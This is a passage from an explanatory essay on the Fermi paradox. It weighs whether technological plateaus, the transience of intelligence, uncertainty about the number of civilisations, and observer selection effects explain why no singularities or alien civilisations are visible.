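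Smart's theory must hold nearly as reliably as Garrett's filter. It allows for a few civilisations that resist turning inward, as rare failures of development. If one in 100,000 resisted, a Galaxy that had produced ten million civilisations would have 100 of them still in ordinary space, with perhaps a billion years to become conspicuous.

### Technology that levels off or fades away

Corbet prefers the least exciting explanation, which he calls "radical mundanity". He supposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations and that technology levels off not far above the human level. On this view, either no civilisation can build a Dyson sphere or none has any use for one. He doubts that a technological singularity will happen, and thinks that if it did, it would change the virtual world much more than the physical one.

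Because the limits come from physics, they would apply to every species, whatever its biology or politics. This makes a plateau a better explanation than one that needs millions of civilisations to make the same choice. The evidence for a plateau is thin, though. Corbet mentions that computer chips are improving more slowly and that scientific papers have become less disruptive, but neither trend has stopped AI from improving.

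A plateau alone would not keep civilisations at home, since even near-future human technology might reach the nearest stars. Corbet therefore adds that explorers would get bored and worry that self-copying probes might get out of control. In his example, the Galaxy has 100,000 civilisations and each loses interest after meeting 100 others. Probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light would meet that many in about two million years, after exploring roughly 0.1% of the Galaxy. He concedes that this is probably the weakest part of his argument, because every civilisation would have to stop exploring.

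The discovery of a powerful beacon, a Dyson sphere or an alien artefact in the Solar System would disprove radical mundanity. Failing to find any signals could also count against it. Corbet reports that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect a planet like Earth from up to about 650 light-years away. If 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through his model of the Galaxy, about ten would lie within that distance. Finding nothing in a thorough search at that sensitivity would be hard to reconcile with so many civilisations, unless most of them emitted much less radio than Earth does.

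A civilisation could also have very advanced technology and stay small. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that the absence of visible civilisations shows only that exponential growth cannot last. This would limit expansion, but a slow-growing civilisation might still contain a superintelligence.

In Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel *Permanence*, technological intelligence is a temporary adaptation. Ćirković takes the idea seriously as a scientific hypothesis, although he sees clear flaws in it. Natural selection preserves a trait only while it is useful. Humans could live in a swamp with enough machinery, but sooner or later a war or a breakdown would stop the machinery, and crocodiles, which can live there without it, would replace them. In the novel, species also stop needing to think about skills they have mastered, as people no longer need to think about walking.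 Descendants that live by instinct gradually replace the tool-users on one world after another.

The theory predicts a Galaxy with plenty of life, some ruins and very few active technological species. A species that had kept its technology for hundreds of millions of years would be evidence against the theory. Ćirković objects that a civilisation could keep adding layers of safeguards, each ready to take over when another fails. Timing is also a problem, because some species in the novel travel between the stars for millions of years, which might be long enough to cross the Galaxy.

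A singularity would make the theory harder to defend, because a machine that stores its design exactly and checks every copy need not evolve. But machines that spread between stars might make copying errors. Natural selection would then act on them, and simple machines that only reproduce could outcompete intelligent ones.

### What the silence rules out

Let N be the number of other civilisations that are near enough and old enough for people to have seen the results of a singularity. Let f be the fraction of them that reach one, and v the fraction of those that astronomers would have noticed by now. Each civilisation then has a probability fv of being a visible singularity. If the civilisations are independent, the probability that people see none is

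(1 − fv)ᴺ

The figures in this table are invented.

| Civilisations (N) | Reach a singularity (f) | Visible if they do (v) | Probability of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |

In the first row, fv is 0.05 and silence would be very surprising. Silence would not be surprising if civilisations were rare, if few of them reached a singularity, or if the results were hard to see. In the last row, a singularity is a general pattern, yet silence is slightly more likely than in the row above, where hardly any species reaches one.

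The absence of visible civilisations therefore limits the product of N, f and v, the expected number of visible singularities. If that number were three, the probability of seeing none would be about 5%. Kurzweil explains the absence with a low N, Smart and Garrett's later work with a low v, and Corbet mainly with a low f. Panov assumes intelligent life is common and asks what its technology must be like for people not to see it, which amounts to solving for v.

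The value of v depends on what a singularity leads to. Sandberg and colleagues report that present-day humanity's radio emissions would be detectable only within about 60 light-years, so a superintelligence that used no more power than a few countries could easily escape notice. A civilisation that captured the light of a whole galaxy would be much easier to find, but a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which more than 85% of the starlight was being used. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore fairly good evidence against a Galaxy crowded with civilisations that expand as Kurzweil describes, but poor evidence against superintelligences that do not expand.

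The formula's assumption of independence also matters. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to physics stopping every species short of a singularity, and otherwise takes fv to be 0.05. The silence would raise that probability to about 99% if they knew that N was 100, but only to 51% if they knew that N was 1. How strongly the silence counts as evidence about f therefore depends heavily on how many civilisations there have been.

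### How many civilisations there may have been

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that there have been very few civilisations. Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. The time intelligence takes to evolve has no obvious connection to the Sun's lifespan. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, Carter reasoned, it should have appeared on a younger Earth. If it usually takes much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before it appears, and on the few where it does appear, it tends to appear late. He concluded that human evolution had included one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than Earth stays habitable.

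With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets that succeed, the last step comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the time available. This fraction is a half for one step and two thirds for two, which is why Carter thought there were only one or two. Later research suggests that Earth will remain habitable for only about another billion years, which would mean humans appeared about 80% of the way through. That fits four or five steps better.

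*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether any steps were hard. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each appears to have happened only once, but that may not mean it was improbable. Similar lineages may have died out without leaving fossils, or the first success may have prevented others. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

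They also explain why humans could have arrived late without being improbable. Humans need more than half of today's level of oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. On this account, humans evolved late because Earth was not suitable for them earlier. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. A planet at 70% might therefore support people as clever as humans who could never smelt metal in a furnace open to the air, which would be a serious obstacle to developing computers.

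Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their argument shows that a late arrival is poor evidence of rarity, but not that intelligent life is common. The rise of oxygen may have needed unusual geology, in which case the improbable step would be geological rather than biological.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that people find the silence puzzling because they ignore how uncertain N is. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make civilisations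 extremely rare.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses its own estimates of the real uncertainties and finds that the average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. It puts the chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy at 52% before accounting for the failure to detect aliens, and at 53% to 99.6% afterwards. The lower figure is based on failed searches for signals from 1,000 stars, and the higher one on the apparent absence of alien settlement. The chance that humans are alone in the observable universe is then 39% to 85%.

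These percentages depend on judgement, above all about how often life begins, a rate the paper treats as uncertain by about 200 orders of magnitude. Using the spread of published estimates instead, the paper found about a 30% chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy, before taking into account that no alien civilisations have been observed. By either method, it is quite plausible that the Galaxy has no other civilisations, even without a future filter.

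They also show that silence lowers an estimate most where the estimate was least certain. It therefore greatly reduces their estimate of how often life begins, but hardly changes their estimate of how long civilisations last. The same reasoning applies to f, the share of species that reach a singularity. Someone who puts f between 1% and 99%, but has almost no idea how often life begins, should mostly conclude from the silence that life is rare.

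### The one planet people were certain to find

We can learn little from Earth about how rare technological species are, because everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where one arose. The same selection bias affects charts of Earth's milestones. Some philosophers reply that one's own existence favours theories in which many observers exist, but that principle is disputed and leads to strange conclusions.

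The same selection effect applies to evidence from Earth's past. Life appeared here fairly early, which might suggest that it starts easily. But if intelligence then takes billions of years to evolve, intelligent observers will exist only on planets where life started early, whether or not it starts easily. Corbet's expectation of a modest number of civilisations relies on the principle that humans are nothing special, but humans could be typical of technological species whether such species are common or rare.

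A selection effect may account for some of the silence. If expanding machines take over every planet they reach, a new species can evolve only where the machines have not arrived, so it will find its own neighbourhood free of them. The emptiness of other galaxies is better evidence in this respect, because machines that had taken over a distant galaxy would not have kept humans from evolving here.

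Humans had to evolve and build telescopes before they could wonder why they see no alien civilisations, but they did not have to go on to build a superintelligence. Because being observers guarantees only certain things about their past, this selection effect cannot explain away whatever they decide to do next.

Other planets could provide evidence without this bias. Mills and colleagues predict that if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If only the origin of life is hard, signs of life will be rare. If photosynthesis is the hard step, many planets will show signs of simple life but few will have much oxygen. Finding oxygen produced by life on many planets would raise the likely value of N, and continued silence would then be stronger evidence against singularities that are both common and visible. Astronomers would still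 need other evidence to tell whether technology-creating species never had a singularity or had one that left nothing to see.
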